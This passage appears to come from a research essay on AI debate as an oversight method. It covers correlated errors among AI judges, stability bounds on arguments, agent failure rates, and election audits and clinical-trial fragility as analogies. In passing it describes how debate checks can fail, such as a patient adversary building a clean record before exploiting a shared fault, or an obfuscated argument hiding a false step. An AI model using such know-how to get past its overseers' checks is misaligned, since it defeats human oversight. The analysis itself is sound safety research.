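- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judge models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independent errors would have produced less than one such item.
- *SynthAVE* (2026) measures a correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt, worth about 2.6 votes. The panel still did better than every single judge in it.
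- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a majority vote of 15 models that was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When several models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models that forecast the same 568 events. By the formula above, the three are worth 1.2 forecasters.

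Some of the 0.77 correlation in forecasting must reflect events that nobody could have foreseen. Even two perfect forecasters would give the same probability for every event, so surprising outcomes would make them wrong by the same amount. But the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters for comparison, so unpredictable events are unlikely to explain all of the 0.77.

These correlations are far above 0.01, which already caps the effective number at 100. At 0.39, the cap is 2.6. A prover that supports a claim about software with thirty reviews from thirty language models may have little more evidence than two or three independent reviews. The voting construction of 2025 would not work with such evidence, which could not supply even nine independent votes at a single level.

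Similarity between models can help in debate, because the estimator has to match the prover's abilities. The evidence, however, should come from sources that are as different as possible. If a developer uses one family of models to argue, produce the evidence and judge, the similarity helps with arguing but is harmful in the other two roles.

### Whether anyone can verify independence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the independence of evidence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles." Asking the human judge a question reveals the answer in one case, but independence depends on how answers vary together across many cases. If 99 studies all support a drug, the list of answers is the same whether they agree because the drug works or because they share a flaw.

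Past cases can help if their right answers are known. The post on correlated evidence suggests estimating the correlation from many earlier debates with the same prover, then refusing to trust a vote if the Cantelli bound is too high. This takes a lot of data because shared failures are rare. With error rates of 1%, a correlation of 0.01 raises the chance that a given pair of votes fails together from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The hidden fault in the earlier example would appear in about one in 2,400 cases. As the post notes, a patient adversary could also build up a clean record before exploiting a shared fault. And right answers are mostly available for easy questions, which may not have the same shared faults as the hard ones that need debate.

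Choosing varied sources helps, within limits. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. If these figures held for larger panels, any number of judges from one family would be worth at most 1.9 independent votes, and any number from different families at most 2.9. Evidence of different kinds, such as a test run, a formal proof and a human review, might do better, but these measurements don't show how much better.

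The corrected definition's bound of ρ·ε covers every pattern of errors, so applying it does not require verifying that errors are independent. But ε has to include the shared faults. If the checks used to estimate ε miss those faults, the estimate will be too low, and so will the bound.

A shared fault can also make the rule itself wrong, which ρ does not measure. Suppose the rule concludes that a drug works if most studies of it followed accepted methods and found that it works. If those methods share a flaw, the subclaims can all be true and the drug still useless, because the rule treated the studies as independent evidence.

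The prover could make independence a separate subclaim, so that the rule requires a favourable majority and no common fault. This adds 1 to ρ, as the subclaim about a complete list of studies does, and lets the opponent attack the assumption directly. The difficulty is ending that branch in a claim that a judge can settle. A judge can easily check that two laboratories used different suppliers. It is harder to check that they have no fault in common, because that claim covers every possible fault, including those nobody has thought of. Arguing for it may take further evidence, whose independence the prover would also have to defend.

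## Long chains in which every step must hold

An argument is least stable when every step must hold, and many long arguments have this form. Suppose the conclusion of an engineer's report depends on all 100 of its steps, and each step has a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If no two errors ever occur together, every such report contains exactly one wrong step, so the chance is zero. If the errors always occur together, the chance is 99%. Knowing only that each step has a 99% chance of being right therefore guarantees nothing about the conclusion.

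Multiplying also works for dependent steps if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps hold. Joseph Carlsmith combined six premises this way in his estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI. Without these conditional probabilities, only the worst case is safe to rely on.

When every step must hold and the steps are reliable enough to be useful, the worst case is not much worse than the case where errors are independent. For a 95% chance that all 100 steps are right, the error rate per step must be below one in 2,000 in the worst case, or below about one in 1,950 if the errors are independent.

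### Adams's bound

The philosopher Ernest Adams, who developed a logic for uncertain premises in the 1960s and 1970s, proved a general form of this worst case. He defined the *uncertainty* of a statement as one minus its probability, and showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This is because the conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false.

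Four premises with probabilities of 98%, 99%, 95% and 97% therefore give a conclusion with a probability of at least 89%. With a hundred premises at 99% each, the uncertainties add up to 100%, so the lower bound on the conclusion's probability is 0%.

If q premises each have uncertainty ε, Adams's bound is q·ε, the same as the stability bound for a conjunction with ρ = q. Neither bound assumes independence. Adams's bound also allows premises to have different uncertainties, and it applies to every valid argument, including those whose conclusion might be true even if a premise is false.

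Adams and Levine (1975) refined the bound for arguments that do not need all their premises. A set of premises is *essential* if the argument is no longer valid without them, and *minimal* if no smaller set inside it is essential. Each premise gets a weight of 1/s, where s is the size of the smallest minimal essential set that contains it. If no such set contains it, its weight is zero. The conclusion's uncertainty is then at most the weighted sum of the premises' uncertainties.

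For the museum that required the right canvas and two of three sound attributions, this gives the canvas a weight of 1 and each expert a weight of ½. These are also the dual weights from the calculation of ρ. The two sets of weights are related because whenever the conclusion is false, the false premises form an essential set, and the weights in any essential set add up to at least 1. So if all the subclaims are true, the Adams–Levine weights always satisfy the constraints of the dual program.

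These weights are not always the best. Suppose we can conclude that a parcel arrived either from the recipient's signature alone, or from three other facts together: the van reached the street, the courier rang the right bell, and a neighbour took the parcel in. Breaking the argument requires removing the signature and one of the other facts, so every premise gets a weight of ½, and the total is 2. But every essential set contains the signature, so putting a weight of 1 on the signature and none on the rest also works, and ρ is 1.

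### The preface paradox

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who has checked and believes every statement in their book, but writes in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

Probabilities make the situation less strange. If a book has 500 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that it contains no mistake is about 0.7%. An author who believes whatever is highly probable can believe each statement and also believe that at least one is false. But the author must then give up the principle that if we believe several things, we may also believe all of them together. Philosophers who want to keep that principle have to explain what is wrong with saying in the preface that the book contains a mistake.

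A judge in a debate is like the book's reader. The judge may find each of 500 statements convincing and still not have a good reason to accept all of them. The remark in the preface would be just as reasonable if the book happened to be flawless.

In the earlier example, a dishonest estimator spread ten small doubts over a true argument, but an honest estimator can do the same. If 1% of the statements in books of this quality are usually wrong, then estimates of a 99% chance that each statement is true and a 0.7% chance that the whole book is true are accurate on average. A prover defending one of the rare flawless books could show only that each statement's estimate was off by one percentage point, which is too little to earn clear credit for being right.

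### Why grouping the steps does not help

Organising a long chain into stages can make it look more stable. For example, a prover can divide a proof with 1,024 steps into two halves and claim that both are correct, then divide each half again, and so on for ten levels. Each claim then depends on only two subclaims, so ρ is 2 at every level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this kind of halving to show that any claim with a checkable proof fits their recursive framework.

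The total has not changed. For n = 2^d steps there are d levels, and

ρ^d = 2^d = n.

We can also see this without multiplying. The top claim is true exactly when all n steps are correct, however the prover brackets them. The whole tree is therefore one conjunction of n steps, and its ρ is n if they are all correct. Grouping a thousand steps in tens gives the same result, with a ρ of 10 at each of three levels.

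This matters for Li and colleagues' protocol, in which the opponent checks ρ one level at a time. The halved proof passes the check at every level when the limit is 4, but if it has one false step, the opponent finds that step in only one debate out of 1,024. In prover-estimator debate with ρ set to 2, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/2,048.

A low ρ per level is therefore reassuring only if it is well below the number of subclaims, as it is for a two-to-one majority among 99 subclaims. For a conjunction of true subclaims, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so debate saves no work compared with reading the whole tree.

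### An error budget for the judge

The debate theorems assume the judge answers correctly, but the definition of stability also gives a simple bound for a judge who makes mistakes. The following derivation is not a theorem from the debate papers.

Suppose the judge's answer to each bottom question is wrong with a probability of at most ε, and every claim in the tree is ρ-stable at the true answers. By the definition, the claims one level up are wrong with a probability of at most ρ·ε, and each further level multiplies the bound by ρ again, as in the billing software example. After d levels,

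P[the top claim comes out wrong] ≤ ρ^d·ε.

| Tree with three levels | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor by which errors can grow | 8 | 64 |
| Bound on the top claim's error if the judge errs 0.1% of the time | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Highest judge error that keeps the top claim's error within 5% | 1 in 160 | 1 in 1,280 |

Even if both debaters play perfectly, the debate can only establish what the judge's answers imply. With a ρ of 4 and a judge who errs 1% of the time, the bound is 64%. Questions on which one rater in four disagrees would need a great deal of averaging to reach one error in 1,280.

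How pessimistic the bound is depends on the aggregator. If each claim needs all four of its subclaims to hold, ρ is 4, and a tree with three levels of such claims has 64 bottom questions. Independent errors at a rate of 0.1% then make the top claim wrong 6.2% of the time. The bound is 6.4%, so for conjunctions it is a fair forecast as well as a guarantee. If each claim is instead decided by a majority of 99 subclaims that split 66 to 33, ρ is almost the same, but independent errors at that rate would practically never reach the top.

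### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

The arithmetic of chains predicts how much more often AI systems will fail on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, provided data to test this. It measures a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The probability of success then declines exponentially with the task's length, as a radioactive atom's chance of surviving does with time, so doubling the length squares the probability.

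This curve fitted agents' results on METR's 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and reasoning about as well overall as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. The simpler curve predicts that tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are 0.32 times as long as tasks it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. He presented this as suggestive because he had not done a formal statistical comparison of the curves.

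Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted curves that allowed the rate to rise or fall during a task, and for every model the best fit was a falling rate. Ord accepted this result. If it is right, an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail, which would not happen in a chain of equally risky steps.

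But the same curve can appear even if the failure rate never falls during a task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and each kind has its own constant failure rate. As length increases, agents soon fail nearly all the hard tasks, so their successes come mostly from easy ones and the curve flattens. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of the kind METR fits can't rule out even a failure rate that rises during a task.

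Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant within each task, two independent attempts at a one-hour task both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task, even when some tasks are harder than others. If the rate falls during a task, the single task with the matching success rate is longer than two hours, and if the rate rises, it is shorter. For the strongest models in METR's two public datasets, Zhao's median estimates correspond to matching lengths of roughly 1.3 and 1.4 hours, which suggests that the rate rises.

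That conclusion is fragile. It assumes that attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and the data can't confirm either assumption. In the newer dataset, the result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times. A task's difficulty for an AI might also grow faster than the time it takes a person. Zhao's safer finding is that none of the main analyses gave statistically clear evidence that the failure rate falls.

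Agents fail more on longer tasks, but it is unclear whether they fail as a chain of independent steps would. The uncertainty is greatest at the high success rates that long arguments need. Ord notes that two curves fit the data about equally well but give task lengths for 99% success that differ by a factor of 20.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An experiment can control the number of steps directly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the formula for a chain with constant, independent accuracy p and no correction of mistakes. The number of steps a model completes without error with probability s is

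H = ln(s)/ln(p).

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets it complete a chain ten times as long.

To test whether real models behave this way, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of five-letter words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but without written reasoning, even the best of the smaller open models they tested had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Their accuracy fell as the task went on.

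Part of the cause was the length of the conversation. To test whether earlier mistakes also mattered, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Larger models did better in long conversations but were still affected by their own mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected, even when all their earlier answers were wrong.

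Self-conditioning, in which a model's early mistakes make later ones more likely, threatens arguments that can tolerate a few errors more than it threatens conjunctions. A conjunction fails at the first mistake, and self-conditioning starts only after that, so it can't explain the failure. But if one model judges 99 studies in a single conversation and self-conditions, its mistakes will cluster, and a majority that would have survived scattered errors can fail.

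Reasoning also made much longer chains possible. When models had to add up many numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025 and the task is artificial, so the figures are better evidence of how much small differences in accuracy matter than of what current systems can do.

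### A million steps without an error

The obvious way to stop errors from compounding is to correct them before the next step depends on them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had gone wrong within a few hundred moves.

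Their system makes a separate language model call for each move and includes only the information needed for that move. It samples answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. It also discards answers with warning signs such as a faulty format, since these often accompany faulty reasoning. It completed more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small models that do not reason at length.

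If each vote is independently right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 99%, for example, a single vote per move gives essentially no chance of a million correct moves. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to about 34%, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%. Each additional vote in the lead divides the error rate per move by 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

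The chain is still unstable, with a ρ of 1,048,575, but the error rate per move is now about one in 100 million. The uncertainties therefore add up to about 1%, and Adams's bound guarantees a 99% chance of success even if errors at different moves depend on each other. The calculation does require votes on the same move to be independent enough.

Voting on each step also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. If a model usually gets a certain step wrong, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues also assume that someone has already divided the task into steps. The Towers of Hanoi meets both conditions unusually well, because every move has a single right answer that follows from a simple rule. An obfuscated argument violates the first condition by design, since neither debater can tell which of its subclaims is false.

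The timing of the vote matters too. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of steps a model could handle in one turn. In that test the model gave only a total for the whole chain, so the vote came after the errors had accumulated.

### Mathematical proofs

In a mathematical proof, a gap in any step leaves the theorem unproved, and independent lines of evidence usually can't fill it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give proofs as the typical example of claims that depend precisely on every subclaim, and contrast them with scientific knowledge from noisy evidence. They suggest requiring debaters to support mathematical subclaims with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and using prover-estimator debate for less exact subclaims.

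Suppose a safety argument for a bridge has 90 mathematical steps and ten empirical ones, such as a claim about the strength of the steel, and all 100 must hold. Its ρ is 100. If the prover supplies a Lean proof of the mathematical part, two subclaims replace those 90 steps. One is that Lean accepts the proof, which anyone can confirm by running Lean. The other is that the formal statement correctly expresses the mathematical claim used in the argument. The ten empirical steps remain, so ρ falls to 12.

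This is consistent with the lower bound of Li and colleagues, which applies when the only way to settle a step is to ask the human judge. Lean settles the mathematical steps by computation. The judge still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The formal statement is usually much shorter than the proof, but it may rely on a long series of definitions.

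The prover also has to be able to write out the whole proof in more detail than mathematicians normally use. If it can, doubly-efficient debate is an alternative. Recursive debate was supposed to help with arguments too long to write out, and Lean doesn't help with those either.

A formal proof also doesn't make the ten empirical steps any more certain. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, they alone can make the conclusion about the bridge wrong up to 10% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it an "optimistic hope" that all relevant problems are either exact enough for formal proof or supported by enough evidence to be stable. A chain of ten empirical claims that must all hold meets neither condition unless each claim is nearly certain.

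## Questions whose answer lies close to a threshold

An argument whose steps must all hold is unstable because of its form, and the prover may be able to find a more stable argument for the same answer. Other arguments are unstable because the evidence is so close to the point where the answer changes that a very small change in the evidence would reverse the answer. A question with evidence this close is a *knife-edge* question, and the distance to that point is the *margin*.

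Overlapping tests made the argument about the billing software more stable, but when a candidate wins an election by a handful of votes, a prover gains little from a different argument. Unless the judge can determine the result of a recount directly, the prover's defence still depends on the individual ballots.

### The stability of a vote

Suppose two candidates share a large number of votes, and the winner leads by a fraction μ of the total. The winner then has a share of (1 + μ)/2. Treat each ballot as a subclaim. Moving one ballot from the winner to the loser closes the gap by two votes, so it takes errors in a fraction μ/2 of all ballots to reverse the result. The earlier formula for "at least k of q" divides the number of true subclaims by the number that must fail. Here that means dividing (1 + μ)/2 by μ/2, which gives

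ρ = (1 + μ)/μ = 1 + 1/μ.

This is an approximation for large votes. For 50 votes against 49, it gives 100 instead of 50, because it treats half a ballot as enough to reverse the result.

Three elections show how widely margins vary. James Talarico won the U.S. Senate election in Texas in November 2026 by nearly 1.2 million of about 10 million ballots, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). That same month, a seat in the Pennsylvania House changed hands by 30 votes out of 28,560, according to WPSU's *Midterms are officially over as Pennsylvania certifies results* (2026). In 2000, George W. Bush carried Florida by 537 votes out of the 5.8 million cast for him or Al Gore.

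| Contest | Margin μ | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-to-one majority | 33.3% | 4 |
| Texas, US Senate, 2026 | about 12% | about 9.3 |
| Any contest with a 1% margin | 1% | 101 |
| Pennsylvania House, 41st district, 2026 | 0.105% | about 950 |
| Florida, president, 2000 | 0.0092% | about 10,800 |

Only majorities of at least two to one therefore meet a limit of 4. The Texas result, which few people would call close, has more than twice the permitted ρ.

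Li and colleagues think one should be very suspicious of an argument that is highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence and relies on fuzzy human judgment at each step. Most ballots can be read without fuzzy judgment, and a high ρ does little harm if the subclaims are reliable enough. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Post-Election Audits Confirm Accuracy of 2024 General Election* (2024) reports that officials in a statewide audit counted more than 37,000 ballots by hand and found six discrepancies, or about 1.6 per 10,000. At that error rate, the bound ρ·ε for a contest with a 1% margin is below 2%. Kansas had such a contest in 2026, when Cindy Holscher was elected governor by 11,100 votes with 1.119 million people voting, according to KSAL's *November Election Certified Following Audits*. For Florida in 2000, the same error rate gives a bound above 100%, which provides no guarantee.

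### Checking an election by sampling

Like the opponent in Li and colleagues' debate, election officials have a claimed result and a long list of claimed answers, and they want to avoid checking every one. Several US states use a *risk-limiting audit*, which caps the chance of letting a wrong outcome stand at a fixed *risk limit*. An outcome is wrong if a full hand count of the paper ballots would produce a different winner.

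The version called *ballot comparison* works like this:

1. Officials fix the machine's reading of every ballot and prepare a *ballot manifest*, a list of where all the paper ballots are stored.
2. They pick ballots at random, often starting from a number that they generate by rolling ten-sided dice in public.
3. People read the chosen ballots and compare each one with the machine's record.
4. If there are few enough errors, the outcome stands. Otherwise officials draw more ballots, and they may end up counting all of them by hand.

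The margin μ determines the sample size. If the reported winner lost, at least a fraction μ/2 of the machine's records must be wrong, so the chance that n randomly chosen records are all right is at most (1 − μ/2)^n. To bring this below 5%, officials need to check about 6/μ ballots and find no errors. That is 17 ballots for a two-to-one majority, about 600 for a margin of 1%, and about 65,000 for Florida in 2000. Audits that tolerate a few errors need somewhat larger samples.

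Li and colleagues' opponent would need only about 300 ballots for the 1% margin, because the dual weights fall entirely on ballots recorded for the winner. A real audit also has to account for the other ballots, since one that the machine recorded as blank may contain a vote for the loser.

Colorado uses ballot comparison statewide. Boulder County's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026) reports that a check of 289 of the about 100,000 ballots cast in the county's June 2026 primary found no discrepancies. The state set the sample size based on turnout and how close the contests were. If an audit finds too many errors, workers draw more ballots, and further errors trigger a full recount. That had never happened in Colorado as of November 2022, according to CPR News' *Colorado’s ballot counting machines tallied votes securely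 and accurately, post-election audit finds* (2022).

When a voting system keeps no record that officials can match to individual ballots, they can still use *ballot polling*, which works like an opinion poll of the paper ballots. In a sample of n ballots, the random error in the measured margin is about 1/√n. This error has to be well below the margin μ, so n grows with 1/μ² instead of 1/μ. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) gives the sample sizes that an established method would have needed in 2016 for a 90% chance of finishing in one round. Alabama, with a margin of 28.75%, needed 122 draws, and Florida, with a margin of 1.24%, needed 65,051. Florida's margin was 23 times smaller and its sample 533 times larger, which is close to 23 squared. The paper's own method cuts the Florida sample by 28%, but its samples grow in almost the same way as the margin shrinks.

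Making the prover commit to an answer for each subclaim greatly reduces the checking needed. In an election audit that compares ballots with their records, one mismatch is direct evidence of an error, whereas a single ballot in a poll is almost no evidence of who won. The stability-checking debate shares this advantage of ballot comparison, and the work it requires at each level also grows with 1/μ.

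Pennsylvania's audit compared whole batches of ballots with their machine totals. This method works with less detailed records but requires more counting, because workers have to count every ballot in a chosen batch. In 2024 they drew only 55 batches, which contained those 37,000 ballots.

Sampling stops being useful for very close contests. In the Pennsylvania House race, which Lancaster County recounted, a comparison audit at a 5% risk limit would need to check about 5,700 ballots, a fifth of the total, without finding an error. Scaling up the Florida figure suggests that a ballot-polling audit would need about nine million draws, in a district with 28,560 votes. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) notes that an audit may lead to a complete hand count if the result is very close, or if counting errors are large compared with the margin.

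Election audits and debate differ most in close cases. When a vote is close, officials can count every ballot. A debate has no practical equivalent, so a prover whose argument is close to the threshold loses. As a result, debate fails to confirm some true answers that an election office would confirm with a few days' work.

Audits also share a weakness with debates in which the prover supplies the list of evidence. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that all audits rely on a paper trail that is complete and accurate enough for a full hand count to give the right winner. If someone removed ballots before officials drew up the manifest, no sample of the remaining ballots would reveal it. The paper recommends a separate check of how officials stored and accounted for the ballots.

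Even checking every case may not settle a question whose answer lies close to a threshold. In 2001, researchers at the University of Chicago examined about 175,000 Florida ballots that machines had rejected in the 2000 presidential election. Bush stayed ahead under the limited recounts Gore had requested, but Gore narrowly led in several versions of a full statewide review. The result depended on which ballots to include and what counted as a vote, so reading the ballots more carefully could not have settled it.

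### Clinical trials and the fragility index

Medical researchers usually call a trial's result statistically significant if its p-value is below a threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. The *fragility index* measures how close a significant result is to this threshold. It is the smallest number of patients in the group with fewer events, such as deaths, whose outcomes would have to change from "no event" to "event" for the result to no longer be significant.

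Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and 5 die with the treatment and 16 without it. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for such counts, gives a p-value of 0.019. With 6 deaths in the treated group it would be 0.040, and with 7 it would be 0.074. The fragility index is therefore 2, because two more deaths in the treated group would raise the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05.

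This gives a lower bound on ρ if we treat each patient's recorded outcome as a subclaim and the significance test as the aggregator. Any two of the 95 survivors in the treated group form a sensitive block. Weighting these pairs equally shows that ρ is at least 95/2, or 47.5.

Walsh and colleagues (2014), in *The Statistical Significance of Randomized Controlled Trial Results Is Frequently Fragile*, calculated the fragility index for 399 trials with significant results in leading medical journals. The median index was 8, in trials with a median of 682 patients, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. In 53% of the trials, more patients were lost to follow-up than the number whose outcomes would have had to change for the result to lose significance. Later surveys of particular fields often report lower values. Ridgeon and colleagues (2016), for example, found a median of 2 in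 56 critical care trials. Khan and colleagues (2020) studied 167 trials without a significant result and found that a median of 8 patients' outcomes would have to change to make the result significant.

Patients who drop out are a more realistic source of error than wrongly recorded deaths, which are rare. But in a trial with eight missing patients and an index of 8, the missing data would overturn the result only if the missing patients in the treated group had done unusually badly. The comparison shows that missing data could have overturned many results, but not that it probably did.

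Carter, McKie and Storlie (2017) put the main objection in the title of their paper, *The Fragility Index: a P-value in sheep's clothing?* For a trial of a given size and event rate, the index mostly restates the p-value. In the example, five deaths give an index of 2 and a p-value of 0.019, while six give an index of 1 and a p-value of 0.040. Low values also result from how researchers plan trials. To save money and avoid exposing more patients than necessary, they typically recruit just enough people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expect. If they are right about the effect, the average result is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is less than one standard error beyond the threshold of 1.96.

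The objection is sound, so the index adds little to what a statistician already knows from the p-value and the sample size. For debate, however, expressing the same information as a number of subclaims is useful, because ρ measures stability in that unit.

A second objection is that the label "significant" is much less stable than the estimate behind it. In the example, two more deaths change the label but reduce the estimated benefit only from 11 percentage points to 9. Gelman and Stern made a similar point in the title of a 2006 paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. On this view, a small error could change the answer to "Is p below 0.05?" here, but not the answer to "Did fewer patients die with the treatment in this trial?"

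Asking the second question or running a larger trial helps only up to a point if the argument still goes patient by patient. In a huge trial with the same death rates of 5% and 16%, erasing the benefit would take 11 more deaths for every 95 survivors in the treated group, so ρ is at least 95/11, or about 8.6, however many patients take part. As with votes, a difference of a few percentage points gives a high ρ even when nobody doubts that the difference is real.

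### Results that depend on a few observations

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked how much data one would have to drop to reverse a published conclusion. Trying every subset is not feasible, so their method estimates how much each observation moves the result in a given direction and ranks the observations by that influence. It then drops the most influential ones and repeats the analysis to confirm the change. They found that dropping less than 1% of the sample could overturn several prominent results in economics, though other results were robust.

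One of their examples is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with 16,560 households. The estimated effect on profits was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Dropping one household made it positive, and dropping 15 made it positive and significant. Here the estimate itself changed sign, so the reply that only the label is unstable does not always work. But the original estimate was smaller in magnitude than its standard error, so a careful reader would not have drawn a conclusion from its sign.

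A result that depends on very few observations does not necessarily have a high ρ. If only an error about one particular household could overturn a conclusion, ρ would be 1, and the opponent in Li and colleagues' debate would check that household first. In the trial with 95 survivors, by contrast, any two of them could overturn the result, so the opponent has no reason to check one before another. Broderick and colleagues' method finds one small set of influential observations, but estimating ρ also requires knowing how many other sets could overturn the result and how much they overlap.

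Their results also show why a small standard error is not enough to make a conclusion stable. Standard errors shrink as a sample grows, but the share of the data one must drop to reverse the conclusion does not keep growing. That share depends mainly on the size of the effect relative to the variation in the data.

### Many analysts with the same data

The choice of analysis can also move a result across a threshold. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty of the teams found a significant effect in that direction. The teams' odds ratios, for which 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Nearly all were above 1, so the teams agreed more on the direction of the effect than on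 whether it was significant.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) had 70 teams test nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result, and for three others about 6% did. For the remaining five, the share was between 21% and 37%. The underlying maps of brain activity were much more alike than the yes-or-no answers, especially among teams that differed only in their threshold for significance.

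Some disagreements remain when the estimates are compared. Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. About 25% of the teams' 1,253 statistical models showed a significant negative effect, about 17% showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no significant effect. Differences in the teams' recorded choices explained very little of this variation.

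If a prover cites only one of these analyses, the argument depends on that team's choices. A vote over all the analyses can look much better. With 20 of 29 teams in favour, "most teams found a significant effect" has a ρ of 20/6, or about 3.3, which is within a limit of 4. But that claim is about the teams, and all 29 used the same data, so any bias in the data would affect every vote.

### How often questions are close

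Elections provide the most complete data, because every contest has a published margin. Most are not close enough to need much checking. In *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) calculated that a 1% sample of ballots would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the 2016 presidential result in 42 states, with a risk limit of 5%. For a million ballots, that sample is 10,000 ballots, which is manageable for a county audit but would be a large number of debates for a single training question. Many of those 42 states had margins well below one third and so would fail a limit of 4.

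The medical surveys cannot give a comparable figure for science. All 399 trials had significant results, which journals prefer to publish, so trials that just cleared the threshold are probably overrepresented. Doctors also tend to run trials when they are unsure whether a treatment works, so the surveys mostly leave out questions with obvious answers, such as whether parachutes help people who jump from aircraft. A debate on a question like that would have many stable arguments available.

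A low fragility index also describes only one argument, the one based on the patients in a single trial. Six other trials, laboratory work and years of use may also support the same drug. The claim that it works could then rest on a stable argument even if every trial alone was close to its threshold.

None of these surveys sampled the kind of question developers would use to train AI systems by debate. Developers need debate for questions that are hard to check, and a question can be hard to check even when its answer is far from a threshold. Whether RSA-2048 is prime has a clear answer, and so does whether a large program contains a certain fault. If developers instead use debate mostly to settle disagreements among experts, they will select for questions with evidence on both sides, and answers close to a threshold will be more common than in science as a whole.

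## Restating a question with a margin

Developers can avoid some close cases by changing the question. They can ask whether clearly more than half or clearly fewer than half of the studies of a drug are sound, instead of whether most are, and accept either answer when the share falls in between. Drug regulators have worked this way for decades. For some mathematical questions, no cases fall in between, so the change loses nothing.

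### Promises and gaps

Computer scientists call such a question a *promise problem*, because whoever answers it may assume that the case lies outside the zone. *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (Even, Selman and Yacobi, 1984) uses the idea to define what it means to break a cipher. A program breaks the cipher if it works on keys the cipher generates and messages encrypted with them, whatever it outputs on other inputs. If the definition also required correct answers on malformed inputs, designers might call a cipher secure only because malformed inputs are hard to recognise, even though a program could read every genuine message.

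In *On Promise Problems*, Goldreich (2005) divides possible inputs into those where the answer must be yes, those where it must be no, and those where a method may do anything. In a *gap problem*, the answer depends on a quantity that is either high or low, and the promise rules out the values in between. One of his examples is a calculation that returns yes on at least two thirds of its inputs or no on at least two thirds. We can determine which by taking the majority output on 51 randomly chosen inputs, with less than a 1% chance of error. Without the promise, the outputs might be split almost evenly, and no fixed sample size would be enough.

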